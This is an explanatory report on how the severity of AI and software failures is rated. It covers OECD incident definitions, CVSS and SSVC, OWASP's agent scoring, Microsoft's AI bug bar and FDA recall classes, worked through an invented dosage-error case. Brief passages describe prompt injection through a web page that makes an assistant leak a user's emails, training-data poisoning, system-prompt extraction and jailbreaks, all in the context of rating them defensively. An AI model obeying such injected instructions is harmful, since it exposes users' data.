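# Who decides how severe an AI model failure is, and by what scale

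## What is being rated when an AI failure is called severe?

An AI failure can be a chatbot giving wrong medical advice or a driverless car running through a junction. The people who could repair the system, report the failure to an authority or take the system off the market cannot treat every failure alike, so somebody has to judge how bad each one is. They usually do this with a severity scale, a ranked set of levels with numbers or names such as "minor" and "catastrophic". Software security and medical device regulation have had such scales for decades, and AI companies, legislators and the editors of public databases have added their own in the last few years. The scales do not all measure the same thing, so two people who disagree about whether a failure is severe may be rating different things.

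An invented case makes the differences easier to see. A general-purpose AI assistant answers 2 million questions a week about medicine doses. In 1 answer out of 100,000, or 20 answers a week, it gives a dose ten times too high. Nobody notices for twelve weeks, and by then it has given 240 wrong answers. Two people who followed them end up in hospital, and both recover. Nobody knows of any harm from the other 238.

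The assistant, its maker and the two patients are invented, but similar failures do happen. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (Doshi, 2026) cites the case report of a patient who needed inpatient psychiatric care for bromism, a form of poisoning, after following dietary advice from ChatGPT. It also cites a test by physicians in which four leading chatbots gave unsafe answers 5 to 13% of the time.

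### Severity, probability, risk and priority

Severity is how bad the harm from a failure is, or would be if it happened. Risk combines severity with probability. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, illustrates risk with a chemical plant, where the risk of an explosion is greater if many people live nearby. The explosion is no more likely there, but it would hurt more people.

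In the dosage case, the severity of a single wrong answer is high, because a tenfold overdose of many medicines can kill. The probability of harm depends on whether it is calculated for one user or for the company. With two hospital cases in 24 million questions, a person who asks one question has about a 1 in 12 million chance of ending up in hospital. The company answers 2 million questions a week, so it can expect a hospital case about every six weeks, judging from only two cases. A user could therefore reasonably disregard a failure that the company could not, even though both have the same figures.

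The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of security flaws from 0 to 10. *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page from the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of software flaws, states that CVSS is "not a measure of risk", although people often read severity scores that way.

Repair priority is the order in which someone fixes things, and it depends on cost, timing and circumstance as well as severity. A grave flaw can wait if it is in a machine that nobody has switched on. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, proposes in *Representing Information for Decisions About Vulnerabilities* that an assessment should produce a decision instead of a severity level. It argues that a decision always belongs to someone. The firm that writes a patch faces a different choice from the firm that installs it, and an airline has different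 priorities from a maker of word processors. The categories in CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* are therefore phrased like instructions. They range from "Defer", which means only that nobody need act at present, to "Immediate", which can mean pausing normal operations.

The maker of the dosage assistant might be able to add a filter that blocks any dose above the maximum on the label. If that took only an afternoon, it should be done first, whatever severity score the fault had received.

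### Incidents, hazards and near misses

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. The full definition in Perset and Aranda covers an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm of certain kinds:

- injury or harm to people's health, which includes mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
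- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

A hazard is defined the same way, except that the event or circumstance "could plausibly lead to" such harm and has not yet done so. Perset and Aranda rank serious incidents above ordinary ones, and disasters above both. A serious incident involves a death, serious harm to health or something comparable. A disaster disrupts a whole community and may exceed its capacity to cope. Agreeing on this vocabulary took more than 18 months, according to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, but Perset and Aranda still leave each jurisdiction to decide what "serious" means.

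A near miss is an event that would have caused serious harm but for chance or a late intervention. The OECD's *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition*, a 2023 preparatory paper, uses a self-driving car to distinguish hazards, near misses and incidents. A car on sale with known defects is a hazard. If it fails to stop at a junction, that is a near miss if nobody is harmed and an incident if somebody is. The paper counts an event as a near miss only if circumstances, rather than safety measures, prevented the harm, so a car that an emergency brake stopped in time would not qualify.

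Whether near misses are classified as incidents affects every incident count. Perset and Aranda classify them as hazards, so a count based on their definition of an incident excludes them. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, includes them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes the database's definition as covering any alleged "harm or near harm event".

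The dosage case contains all three. The model's tendency to misplace a decimal point was a hazard from the first week. The two hospital stays were an incident, perhaps a serious one, depending on how a jurisdiction classifies a stay that ends in full recovery. Some of the other 238 answers were probably near misses, where a pharmacist queried the dose or the patient happened not to take it. The number of incidents is also unclear, because one fault produced 240 wrong answers and two injuries, and Sidhu and colleagues list whether a recurring failure counts once or many times as an open problem. The OECD definition includes the phrase "series of events", which at least allows small incidents to add up to a serious one.

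A framework can sort harms this way without rating them. The AI Harm Framework from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates harm that occurred from harm that may occur. It also separates tangible harm, which an observer can verify, from intangible harm, such as a violation of privacy. It left the severity and spread of harm to future versions.

### Flaws, events, capabilities and jailbreaks

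Severity scales also differ in what they rate. Some rate a flaw in a system, whether or not it has hurt anyone. CVSS is one of these, and the National Vulnerability Database uses it to score the innate characteristics of each published flaw. Other scales rate an event by what happened and to whom. Incident databases and most reporting laws work this way.

AI has added two further things to rate. One is a capability, something a model is able to do, such as giving real help to a person who wants to build a biological weapon. Frontier AI companies (those that build the most advanced models) set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they say they will add safeguards or stop. A model can cross a threshold without any failure having occurred. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk,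 including "dangerous capabilities" and, separately, "weapons and cyberattacks". The weapons category covers harm that requires a human to use the AI as a weapon, while the capabilities category covers harm that could equally come from misuse, from an AI system pursuing goals its designers did not intend, or from accident. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the two overlap, and that an AI system that helped to make a bioweapon could belong to both.

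The other new object is a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. A jailbreak is similar to a software flaw, but its severity depends on what the safeguard was blocking. The same jailbreak might get a rude poem from one model and instructions for making a nerve agent from another.

The dosage case contains two things that could be rated, a flaw (the tenfold error) and an event (two people in hospital). It involves no dangerous capability, because the problem is something the model does badly, and no safeguard was bypassed, because the patients asked ordinary questions. A capability threshold or a jailbreak scale would therefore give this failure no rating despite the harm, and this would not be a defect in either.

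### Levels, anchors and averages

Nearly all severity scales are ordinal. Their levels have an order but the steps between them have no fixed size, so level 4 is worse than level 2 and not twice as bad. To keep raters from using the levels each in their own way, the designers attach anchors, concrete descriptions or numbers that tell a rater what belongs where. The scale that Saeri and colleagues gave their experts has anchors for ten kinds of harm. Two of them run as follows:

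| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion and above |

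The levels are very uneven. Level 4 covers everything from around a hundred deaths to a million. In the financial column, a loss of $50 billion has no level, because level 4 stops at $10 billion and level 5 starts at $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues warn that anchors at the same level may not match across kinds of harm. For example, level 5 includes both a million deaths and permanent authoritarian rule over the world, but they suggest that such rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths.

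On this scale the dosage failure is a 2, "Minor", which means injuries but no deaths. On Doshi's scale for medical answers, which runs from 0 to 5, the anchor for level 1 is advice to try a saline rinse, and level 5 covers "stop your insulin" and any dose in the overdose range. Each of the 240 wrong answers in that range would therefore score 5. Neither rating is a mistake, because Doshi's scale measures what an answer could do to a patient who acted on it, while the experts' scale, as used here, measures what did happen. If one of the two patients had died, the failure would have risen to 3 on the experts' scale and stayed at 5 on Doshi's.

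Averaging severity levels can give badly wrong results, though people do it because the levels look like numbers. Suppose system A has two failures, both at level 3, with 50 deaths each. System B has one failure at level 1, which hurt nobody, and one at level 4, which killed 500,000 people. The average is 3 for A and 2.5 for B, so A looks worse despite causing only 100 deaths in total. If level 4 were renumbered as 10 and level 5 as 20, the levels would stay in the same order, but B would average 5.5 and A would still average 3. Both numberings are equally legitimate because an ordinal scale fixes only the order of the levels, yet they rank the two systems in opposite ways. Using the highest level reached, or a count of failures at each level, avoids this problem.

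The psychologist S. S. Stevens, who named the types of measurement scale in the 1940s, held that a meaningful average needs "more than an ordinal assignment of numerals", as *S. S. Stevens Revisited* quotes him. Statisticians have never all accepted this rule. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson objected that people who choose their statistics by Stevens's categories ignore the classical criticisms and several decades of progress in data analysis. An average may well be a useful summary where severity levels are roughly evenly spaced, but it is much harder to defend where they range from a bruise to a million deaths.

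Researchers still average severity ratings, sometimes after arguing against it. Doshi takes the highest severity across categories of risky language, reasoning that severity is "ordinal, not additive", but then averages three raters' scores within each category. Saeri and colleagues also report mean severities, which were 3.49 out of 5 for both dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics (developers racing one another). Yet the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competitive dynamics. The means hide this difference, though it may not be real because the margins of error overlap.

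A more open method is to choose a weight for each severity level and publish it. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) does this for incidents with self-driving vehicles, giving each "Substantial" incident a weight of 10. Only three incidents reached that level and 96% were negligible or minor, so the total depends heavily on that weight. Because the weight is published, readers who prefer another value, such as 50, can recalculate the total.

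### Who decides, and what follows

The developer usually rates a failure's severity first, because it has the logs. Sidhu and colleagues describe how companies discard false alarms from their monitoring systems and assign the remaining alerts severity levels, which determine who handles them. These systems miss many incidents. In a study they cite of cloud services for generative AI, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

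*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) presents a form with 29 fields, seven of them compulsory. Severity is compulsory, and whoever submits the form picks the level, from "hazard" up to "disaster". That person may be an official, a campaigner, a user, someone the failure harmed or an employee of the developer, so the first person to rate a failure may be an outsider. The number of deaths and injuries goes in a separate, optional field. An engineer at the dosage company could tick "incident" and one of the patients could tick "serious incident" without either misstating a fact.

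Regulators apply the thresholds in their own laws. Database editors work from what others have published, and can have to make many judgements about one event. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses a tracker from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which each incident has 30 severity values, covering ten kinds of harm and three ways the harm came about. AI models now act as raters too. Doshi had three of them score 1,200 medical answers in six categories each, a total of 21,600 judgements, which is more than most teams of doctors would agree to make. The comparison with clinicians' ratings was still under way when Doshi published.

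A rating can determine whether a company issues a patch, recalls a product or delays a release. It can also determine whether the company must legally report the failure, and how soon. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the EU's AI Act gives a company 10 days to report a death, 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days for other serious incidents. California's law on frontier models allows 15 days for the failures it covers, and 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A failure below the threshold has no such deadline. In the dosage case, an employee of the company that made the assistant would probably be the first to judge whether two hospital stays meet the threshold.

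## How do software teams score a flaw, and who sets the score?

The engineers at the dosage company would probably already know CVSS, the 0-to-10 scale for security flaws. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a US non-profit, owns it and lets anyone use it for free. Scores up to 3.9 are Low, those from 4.0 are Medium, those from 7.0 are High and those from 9.0 are Critical. FIRST released version 4.0 in November 2023, but many teams still use version 3.1, which is simple enough to calculate by hand.

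### The version 3.1 formula

A rater using version 3.1 makes eight choices, called base metrics. Seven of them carry weights:

| Metric | What the rater decides | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Where the attacker has to be | Anywhere on the network 0.85, a neighbouring network 0.62, on the machine 0.55, physically present 0.20 |
| Attack complexity | Whether the attack needs special conditions | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
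| Privileges required | What access the attacker must already have | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction | Whether somebody else must do something, such as open a file | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Confidentiality | How much data the attacker can read | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |
| Integrity | How much data the attacker can alter | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |
| Availability | How far the attacker can knock the system out | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

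The remaining metric, scope, records whether the damage spreads beyond the component with the flaw. If it does, the formula and the weights for privileges change. If it does not, the rater works out a score for impact and a score for exploitability, as Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* explains, and adds them together:

- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)]
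- Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges × user interaction
- Base score = impact + exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place (a flaw with no impact scores 0)

A flaw scores 9.8, or Critical, if an attacker can reach it over the network with low complexity, no privileges and no action by a user, and if it has high impact on all three properties. The impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or 5.87. The exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89. The sum is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8.

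Now suppose the rater decides that a user has to click on something first. The last weight falls from 0.85 to 0.62, which lowers exploitability to 2.84. The sum is then 8.71, which rounds up to 8.8 and makes the flaw High rather than Critical. If a firm patches Critical flaws within days and High ones within a month, that decision could delay the patch by weeks.

The formula also adds much more to the impact score for the first kind of damage than for the second or third. A flaw that lets an attacker shut a system down completely, without reading or changing anything, has an impact of 3.6. If the flaw also causes a total loss of integrity, the impact rises to 5.2, and adding a total loss of confidentiality raises it to 5.9.

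The constants in the CVSS equation encode the opinions of the people who maintain the scale. *Measuring the CVSS Base Score Equation*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared the scores with the nearest scoring systems that agreed completely with recorded expert opinion. The average gap was 0.13 points and the largest was 0.40. The equation therefore matches the experts' opinions fairly closely, but the comparison doesn't show whether the experts were right about which flaws do the most damage.

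### Ranked groups in version 4.0

Version 4.0 has eleven base metrics and no table of weights. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), the designers started with about 15 million possible combinations of answers, including optional ones about current threats and the user's own systems. They sorted these into 270 groups of roughly equal severity, then had experts compare examples from different groups to produce a ranking from least to most severe.

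Experts then decided where in the ranking each severity band should begin, keeping the boundaries compatible with version 3. The designers fitted the groups in each band into the scores available there. Critical has only eleven, from 9.0 to 10.0. To separate combinations within a group, a calculator looks up the group's score and subtracts a little for each answer that is milder than the worst in the group.

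The example flaw scores 9.3 in version 4.0 if it harms no other system, and it still drops to High if a user must act. Raters must now say whether the user's role is passive, such as viewing a malicious web page, or active, such as dismissing a security warning. The numbers come from a ranking, so they show which flaws are worse but not by how much. CERT/CC, a coordination centre that prefers decisions to scores, has rebuilt version 4.0 as a table that gives "High" or "Critical" without a number.

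### Who fills in the answers

A newly disclosed flaw gets a public identifier called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). The vendor of the faulty product often issues the identifier, and the issuer usually supplies a base score as well. By August 2025, nearly 80% of the organisations in the CVE programme were supplying scores, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a US agency, scores flaws that arrive without a base score.

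For years NIST also published its own score for every flaw in its National Vulnerability Database. A vendor might score a flaw 8.8 and NIST 9.8, and readers would see both. Nobody was responsible for settling the difference. FIRST owns the scale but does not rule on individual scores, so users had to choose between them or, more often, relied on their security software's default setting.

NIST now provides this second opinion much less often. A contract lapsed in February 2024, work on new entries nearly stopped, and the backlog passed 27,000 by the end of 2025. In April, NIST (2026) announced that it would no longer routinely score flaws that the submitter had already scored. It also said it would promptly add details only to flaws that met its criteria for widespread impact, and it marked the rest "lowest priority". Anyone can request a separate score by email.

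NIST officials had defended the independent scores by saying that submitters may be biased. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General replied that NIST had produced no evidence of bias, and estimated that cutting back on scoring would free about $800,000 over two years. It added that a vendor may know things about a flaw that the database's analysts, who work from public information, do not. That knowledge is an advantage, but it makes the vendor's score hard for outsiders to check, and a Critical rating embarrasses the vendor. Even raters with no stake often disagree, so a gap between two scores would not by itself prove bias.

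The volume of reported flaws would have made the old arrangement hard to keep in any case. In May, the inspectors projected that the count would exceed 60,000 in 2026. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that it had passed 100,000 by mid-November. AI tools that find flaws account for some of the growth. NIST is building an AI system to help with the analysis and presented it in its *ITL AI Webinar* (2026). It has also asked the public whether present severity scores are good enough for what ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026) calls "an AI-driven environment".

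The user's own security team sets the final score for its own machines. Under version 4.0, it can replace any of the published base answers to fit its circumstances. If a server sits on an isolated network, the team can change "network" to "adjacent", which lowers the score. It can also record whether anyone is known to be exploiting the flaw. If it leaves that answer blank, the score is calculated as if attacks are under way, so a published base score is close to a worst case. FIRST recommends these adjustments, but they take time, and a team with thousands of flaws may well sort by the published score instead.

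### Adding probability and context

A base score measures how bad a successful attack would be and how easy it would be to carry out. It leaves out how likely anyone is to try. It also leaves out the number of customers affected, the money lost and any threat to life or property, which FIRST lists as outside the scope of CVSS. This is why it is called a measure of severity rather than risk.

Teams that sort flaws by severity alone can overlook ones that attackers use. CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and US federal civilian agencies have to fix these within two weeks. Of the 1,812 flaws from that catalogue tracked in 0dayNews' *Vulnerability Guides*, 64% scored below 9.0, the cut-off for Critical, so a team that fixed only Critical flaws would have left them open. Many of those were presumably High, so a lower cut-off would catch more of them, but the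 list of flaws to fix would be far longer.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), also from FIRST, estimates the missing probability that somebody will exploit a published flaw in the next 30 days. Its machine-learning model uses what is known about each flaw, including any attack code in circulation. FIRST publishes new estimates every day. If one flaw scores 9.8 on CVSS and 0.1% on EPSS, and another scores 7.5 and 60%, a team with time to patch only one should probably patch the second, unless the first is on a machine it cannot do without.

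The EPSS estimate covers attacks anywhere in the world and doesn't measure how much damage they would do to a particular organisation. Reading it alongside the CVSS score is safer than multiplying the two to get risk, because CVSS scores are ordinal and the product would depend on an arbitrary spacing of the levels.

CERT/CC's Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a decision tree. An organisation deciding whether to install a patch works through four questions:

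1. Is anybody exploiting the flaw, or has anybody published a way to do it?
2. How exposed is the affected system to outsiders?
3. Could an attacker automate the attack across many targets?
4. What would a successful attack do to people's safety and to the organisation's essential work?

Each combination of answers leads to an action, such as "Defer" or "Immediate". The tree uses no arithmetic, so nobody has to decide how many points a human life is worth compared with an exposed server. Deciding which branch leads to which action is still a judgement about values, but the tree makes that judgement easier to find and argue with. The drawback is that only the organisation itself can answer the questions about its exposure and essential work.

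### Outages and ordinary bugs

Teams that run online services use another kind of scale, the SEV (severity) level, which the engineer on call assigns when something breaks. Companies write their own definitions, but SEV1 typically means that a service is down for most customers or is losing their data, SEV2 that a major function has failed, and SEV3 that something is broken but customers can work around it. The level determines whom to wake up, how often to update managers and whether the company tells its customers.

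Unlike a CVSS score, a SEV level describes an event in progress. The engineer has to choose it within minutes, with poor information, so a common rule is to pick the higher level when in doubt and lower it later. The person in charge of the response can change it at any time. No outside body reviews the choice, and two companies may use SEV2 for very different incidents.

Software teams often use two fields in the bug tracker for faults that are neither attacks nor outages. A tester sets the severity, meaning how badly the software misbehaves, and a product manager sets the priority, meaning how soon to fix it. Because the fields are separate, the manager can postpone a repair without understating the fault's severity.

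The on-call engineer would have missed the dosage failure because the service was up, it answered quickly, and each wrong dose went out as a normal reply. On a scale based on the share of customers affected, 1 wrong answer in 100,000 would barely reach SEV3. Once the company learned that two people were in hospital, a sensible manager would probably declare a SEV1 because of the injuries and the likely publicity, even though the share of wrong answers had not changed in twelve weeks.

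### Severity scales for AI vulnerabilities

Some AI failures fit the security scales without much trouble. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page, and an AI assistant that reads the page then sends the attacker somebody's emails, confidential data has leaked in the ordinary sense. Microsoft engineers began adapting the company's security ratings to such cases early. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote a supplement to its "bug bar", the list that engineers use to sort security faults, and Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) announced a fuller scheme. Some of its ratings are:

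| What an attacker can do | Severity |
|---|---|
| Take another user's data by injecting instructions, with no click from the victim | Critical |
| The same, but the victim must click | Important |
| Poison the training data of a model whose output other people see | Critical |
| Poison a model whose output only the attacker sees | Low |
| Copy a model whose design or weights are confidential | Critical |
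| Work out whether a confidential record was in the training data | Moderate |
| Extract the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model | Not in scope |
| Influence what the model writes, and nothing more | "Content-related issue" |

The rating drops by one level if the attack needs a click from the victim, much as it does in CVSS. The severity of poisoning depends instead on who sees the result, which is closer to a measure of who gets hurt. The last row has no severity level because Microsoft assesses content separately, under its principles for responsible AI. Dangerous advice that an attacker gets from a model is therefore not rated on the security scale. The company's security response centre applies the ratings, and Microsoft reserves the right to change them at any time.

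Intigriti's *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security* similarly says that CVSS suits many security findings about AI, but that safety findings need criteria specific to the customer. Jailbreaks do not fit neatly into either category. Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a separate scale for them.

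OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, has gone furthest in extending CVSS itself. Its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is for agents, AI systems that plan and take actions with software tools. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the current draft to March. The idea is that the same flaw does more damage in a system that can act on its own. A rater starts with the CVSS version 4.0 score and then gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors, among them autonomy, access to tools, memory and the ability to modify itself. The sum of the factors determines how much of the gap between the CVSS score and 10 to fill:

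- Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
- AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown how to exploit it (the default) and 0.5 if nobody has. The mitigation factor is 1 if defences are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial and 0.67 if they are strong.

OWASP gives the example of a database flaw that scores 8.0 on CVSS. In a passive reporting tool with none of the ten factors, the score stays at 8.0. In an agent whose factors add up to 7, the score rises by 2 × 0.7 × 0.97, or 1.36, to 9.4, which is rated Critical. When the agent adds far more to the score than the flaw did, OWASP advises restricting the agent, because a patch alone would do little to reduce the risk.

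The mitigation factor, applied at the end of the formula, can change a flaw's severity band. With strong defences, the highest possible score is 10 × 0.67, or 6.7, which is Medium. OWASP describes the 0.67 as provisional. With partial defences, the maximum is 8.3, so nothing can be Critical. A company that convinces itself its defences are strong can therefore move any flaw out of the top two bands. OWASP requires evidence that the defences work, but the rater who weighs that evidence may work for the company. OWASP also warns users not to average AIVSS scores because they are ordinal, but the formula adds and multiplies ordinal ratings, so the same warning applies to its inputs.

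### Scoring the dosage failure

CVSS has no good way to score the assistant that gives a dose ten times too high. A rater can score access easily, since anyone can reach the assistant over the network without special privileges. For impact, confidentiality and availability are both "none", because no private data leaked and the service never went down. Integrity is also "none" even though the answers were wrong, because FIRST defines a loss of integrity as an attacker changing data without authorisation, and nobody changed anything here. With "none" for all three, the version 3.1 formula gives 0.0. Leaving the score blank would be more accurate, because readers could take a zero to mean that the failure is harmless.

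In version 4.0, if exploiting a flaw could predictably cause major injury to at least one person, the user's team can select "Safety" as the impact, which ranks above "High". A vendor can also flag the danger, but that does not change the score. When version 3.1 came out, SecurityWeek reported that specialists in healthcare and industrial systems found CVSS scores misleading about real effects. Version 4.0 partly addresses that complaint, but it does not cover the dosage case, where the two patients were hurt without anyone exploiting a flaw.

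Microsoft's classification gives no severity level either. Its nearest entry, "content-related issue", assumes that an attacker influenced the output. AIVSS does produce a score, but not a useful one. Suppose a rater enters 0 for CVSS and 0.5 each for the assistant's use of natural language, unpredictability, opacity and memory of the current conversation. With the default multipliers, the score is 10 × 0.2 × 0.97, or 1.9, which is rated Low. An assistant with the same design that always gave the right dose would also score 1.9.

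The assessment would change if an attacker had caused the error. If someone had poisoned the training data to shift the decimal point, leading to the same 240 wrong answers and two hospital stays, Microsoft would rate the flaw Critical. If the attacker needed no privileges and no help from a user, it would score 7.5 (High) under CVSS version 3.1 for the loss of integrity alone.

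## How does the FDA rate a faulty medical device?

CVSS did not cover the two hospital patients because nobody had attacked anything. US medical device regulation, however, focuses on patients. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees more than 190,000 devices, from surgical masks to pacemakers and diagnostic software. When a firm recalls a device, FDA staff assign the recall to one of three classes according to the danger to health, from Class I (most serious) to Class III (least serious).

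The FDA also sorts types of device into three classes by risk, but numbers them in the opposite order from recalls. A pacemaker is in Class III, the riskiest class of device, so a Class III recall of a pacemaker is for a trivial fault in a product that may be keeping somebody alive.

### The firm starts the recall

Under the federal rules in eCFR's *Title 21*, a firm recalls a product by removing it from the market or correcting it, when the product breaks the law seriously enough for the FDA to take legal action. A device can break the law just by failing to do what its maker says it does. Correction covers repairs, adjustments and new labels, so a firm can recall a device by updating its software while the patient keeps it. If the violation is minor, or there is none, the action is a "market withdrawal" and gets no recall class.

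The manufacturer nearly always acts before the FDA does. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 3,934 device recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. According to GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), manufacturers found the fault themselves in 3,788 of them, or 96%. The FDA found the fault in 145, formally requested one recall, and ordered none.

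A firm that corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health must report this to the FDA within 10 working days of starting. Before that, it usually evaluates the hazard itself to decide whether to act and whether it has to report. *Managing Medical Device Recalls* (Lorell and Niedelman, 2020), slides from a law firm that advises manufacturers, lists some awkward questions at this stage, such as when an "update bulletin" to users is really "an under-the-table recall".

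The firm cannot choose the class, but it has a lot of influence over whether there is a recall to classify. GAO describes a maker of warming blankets for hypothermia patients whose product sometimes overheated and burned people's skin. The maker had not reported the burns, although the law required it to, and an FDA investigator discovered them during an inspection in 2023. The FDA sent a warning letter in March 2024, and a Class II recall began that December.

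### The health hazard evaluation

Once the FDA knows about a recall, it evaluates the health hazard. The regulation, which FindLaw's *Health hazard evaluation and recall classification* reproduces, gives this job to a committee of FDA scientists and lists six factors that they must consider:

1. whether the product has already caused disease or injury
2. whether existing conditions, such as a patient's other illnesses, could expose people to the hazard
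3. the hazard to different groups, such as children and surgical patients, and especially to those at greatest risk
4. how serious the harm would be
5. how likely it is
6. its immediate and long-range consequences

Sometimes one FDA physician evaluates a faulty device alone, according to the FDA's *Health Hazard Evaluations (HHEs) and Health Risk Assessments (HRAs)*. Otherwise, a group of physicians, engineers and other scientists tries to reach a consensus. They start with basic facts, including what the device is for and how many are in use, then review the complaints and injury reports.

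Evaluators using the worksheet in the FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* (2021) rate severity and probability separately. They first choose a level of harm, from no effect on health, through temporary harm and permanent impairment, to a threat to life. They then say whether harm will happen every time, with "reasonable probability", with remote probability or probably not at all, or that they do not know. They also judge whether the user could easily notice the problem.

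On an FDA evaluation form for devices, evaluators estimate the chance of serious harm and the chance of reversible harm, both for all users and for those at greatest risk. A fault that is a nuisance to most adults but dangerous to newborns would get quite different estimates for the two groups, though the published class is still a single number.

The FDA's manual normally allows two working days to evaluate the hazard and two more to assign the class. If the fault is essentially the same as one in an earlier recall, staff can reuse the earlier evaluation. If reports of injuries keep arriving, the committee should re-evaluate the hazard at least every two weeks. Staff in the recall unit can assign Class II or III on their own, but Class I needs approval from the director of the responsible FDA centre or someone the director has chosen.

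The FDA emails the result to the manufacturer. Two trade associations and a group representing healthcare providers complained to GAO that the FDA does not share the factors behind its decision. FDA officials replied that they are available to explain a decision to the manufacturer. The FDA's process is less open than CVSS, where anyone can recalculate a score from the published answers, although the people who make the FDA's decisions know far more medicine than those who score with CVSS.

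### Probability inside the classes

The legal tests leave a lot to judgement. The examples and counts in this table come from GAO:

| Recall class | Legal test | Example | Recalls, 2020 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class I | "Reasonable probability" of serious harm to health or death | Blood pump catheters that pierced the wall of the heart | 350 (9%) |
| Class II | Possible harm that is temporary or medically reversible, or a remote probability of serious harm | Artificial joint parts in defective bags, which could make them wear out sooner | 3,468 (88%) |
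| Class III | Harm to health not likely | Breathing circuits with the wrong expiry date | 116 (3%) |

A recall class rates risk, which combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood. A fault that could kill belongs in Class I if death is reasonably probable and in Class II if it is not. The FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?* describes Class II as including a "slight chance" of serious health problems or death. A device that gives many patients a passing rash can therefore be in the same class as one that very occasionally kills someone. Because 88% of recalls are in Class II, a hospital has to read the notices to decide which to deal with first.

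The boundary between a "reasonable" and a "remote" probability is unclear. For recalls that the agency orders, the FDA's manual defines a reasonable probability as "more likely than not". Lorell and Niedelman write in their slides that the FDA does not use this definition to classify ordinary recalls and has not defined either term for that purpose. In their view, the agency gives more weight to the seriousness of an injury than to its likelihood, and a few actual injuries count heavily. They also quote an FDA medical officer, who said that clinicians assume "a reasonable worse case scenario" when forming conclusions. The slides date from 2020 and are meant for manufacturers, but at least one later recall fits their account well.

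### An insulin pump and its app

In early 2024, version 2.7 of Tandem Diabetes Care's iPhone app for its insulin pumps could crash and restart, sometimes repeatedly. Each restart increased Bluetooth traffic with the pump, which drained the pump's battery. A pump with a dead battery stops delivering insulin, and going without insulin can cause ketoacidosis, which can be fatal.

Tandem began the recall in March by telling customers to install a corrected version of the app. They did not have to return their pumps. By mid-April there were reports of 224 injuries and no deaths. In May the FDA announced that the recall was Class I.

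The recall covered about 86,000 devices, with roughly one reported injury for every 380. Users probably did not report every injury, but even if there were ten times as many, harm would still be far less likely than not. If the FDA had applied the definition it uses for ordered recalls, it could hardly have rated this one Class I. The decision makes more sense if the FDA considered a small chance of death, together with a couple of hundred actual injuries, to be enough.

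### Time, staff and legal powers

Classification takes much longer than the manual's targets suggest. GAO found that the FDA took an average of 45 business days to classify a Class I recall after it began in 2020, and 32 in 2024. For Class III recalls, the average was as high as 81 days in 2021, then fell to 33. Manufacturers cause part of the delay by leaving out information the FDA needs. Since November 2024, the agency has been testing "early alerts" for some potentially high-risk recalls, which can warn the public well before the recall is classified. In one case, it issued the warning three business days after the recall began.

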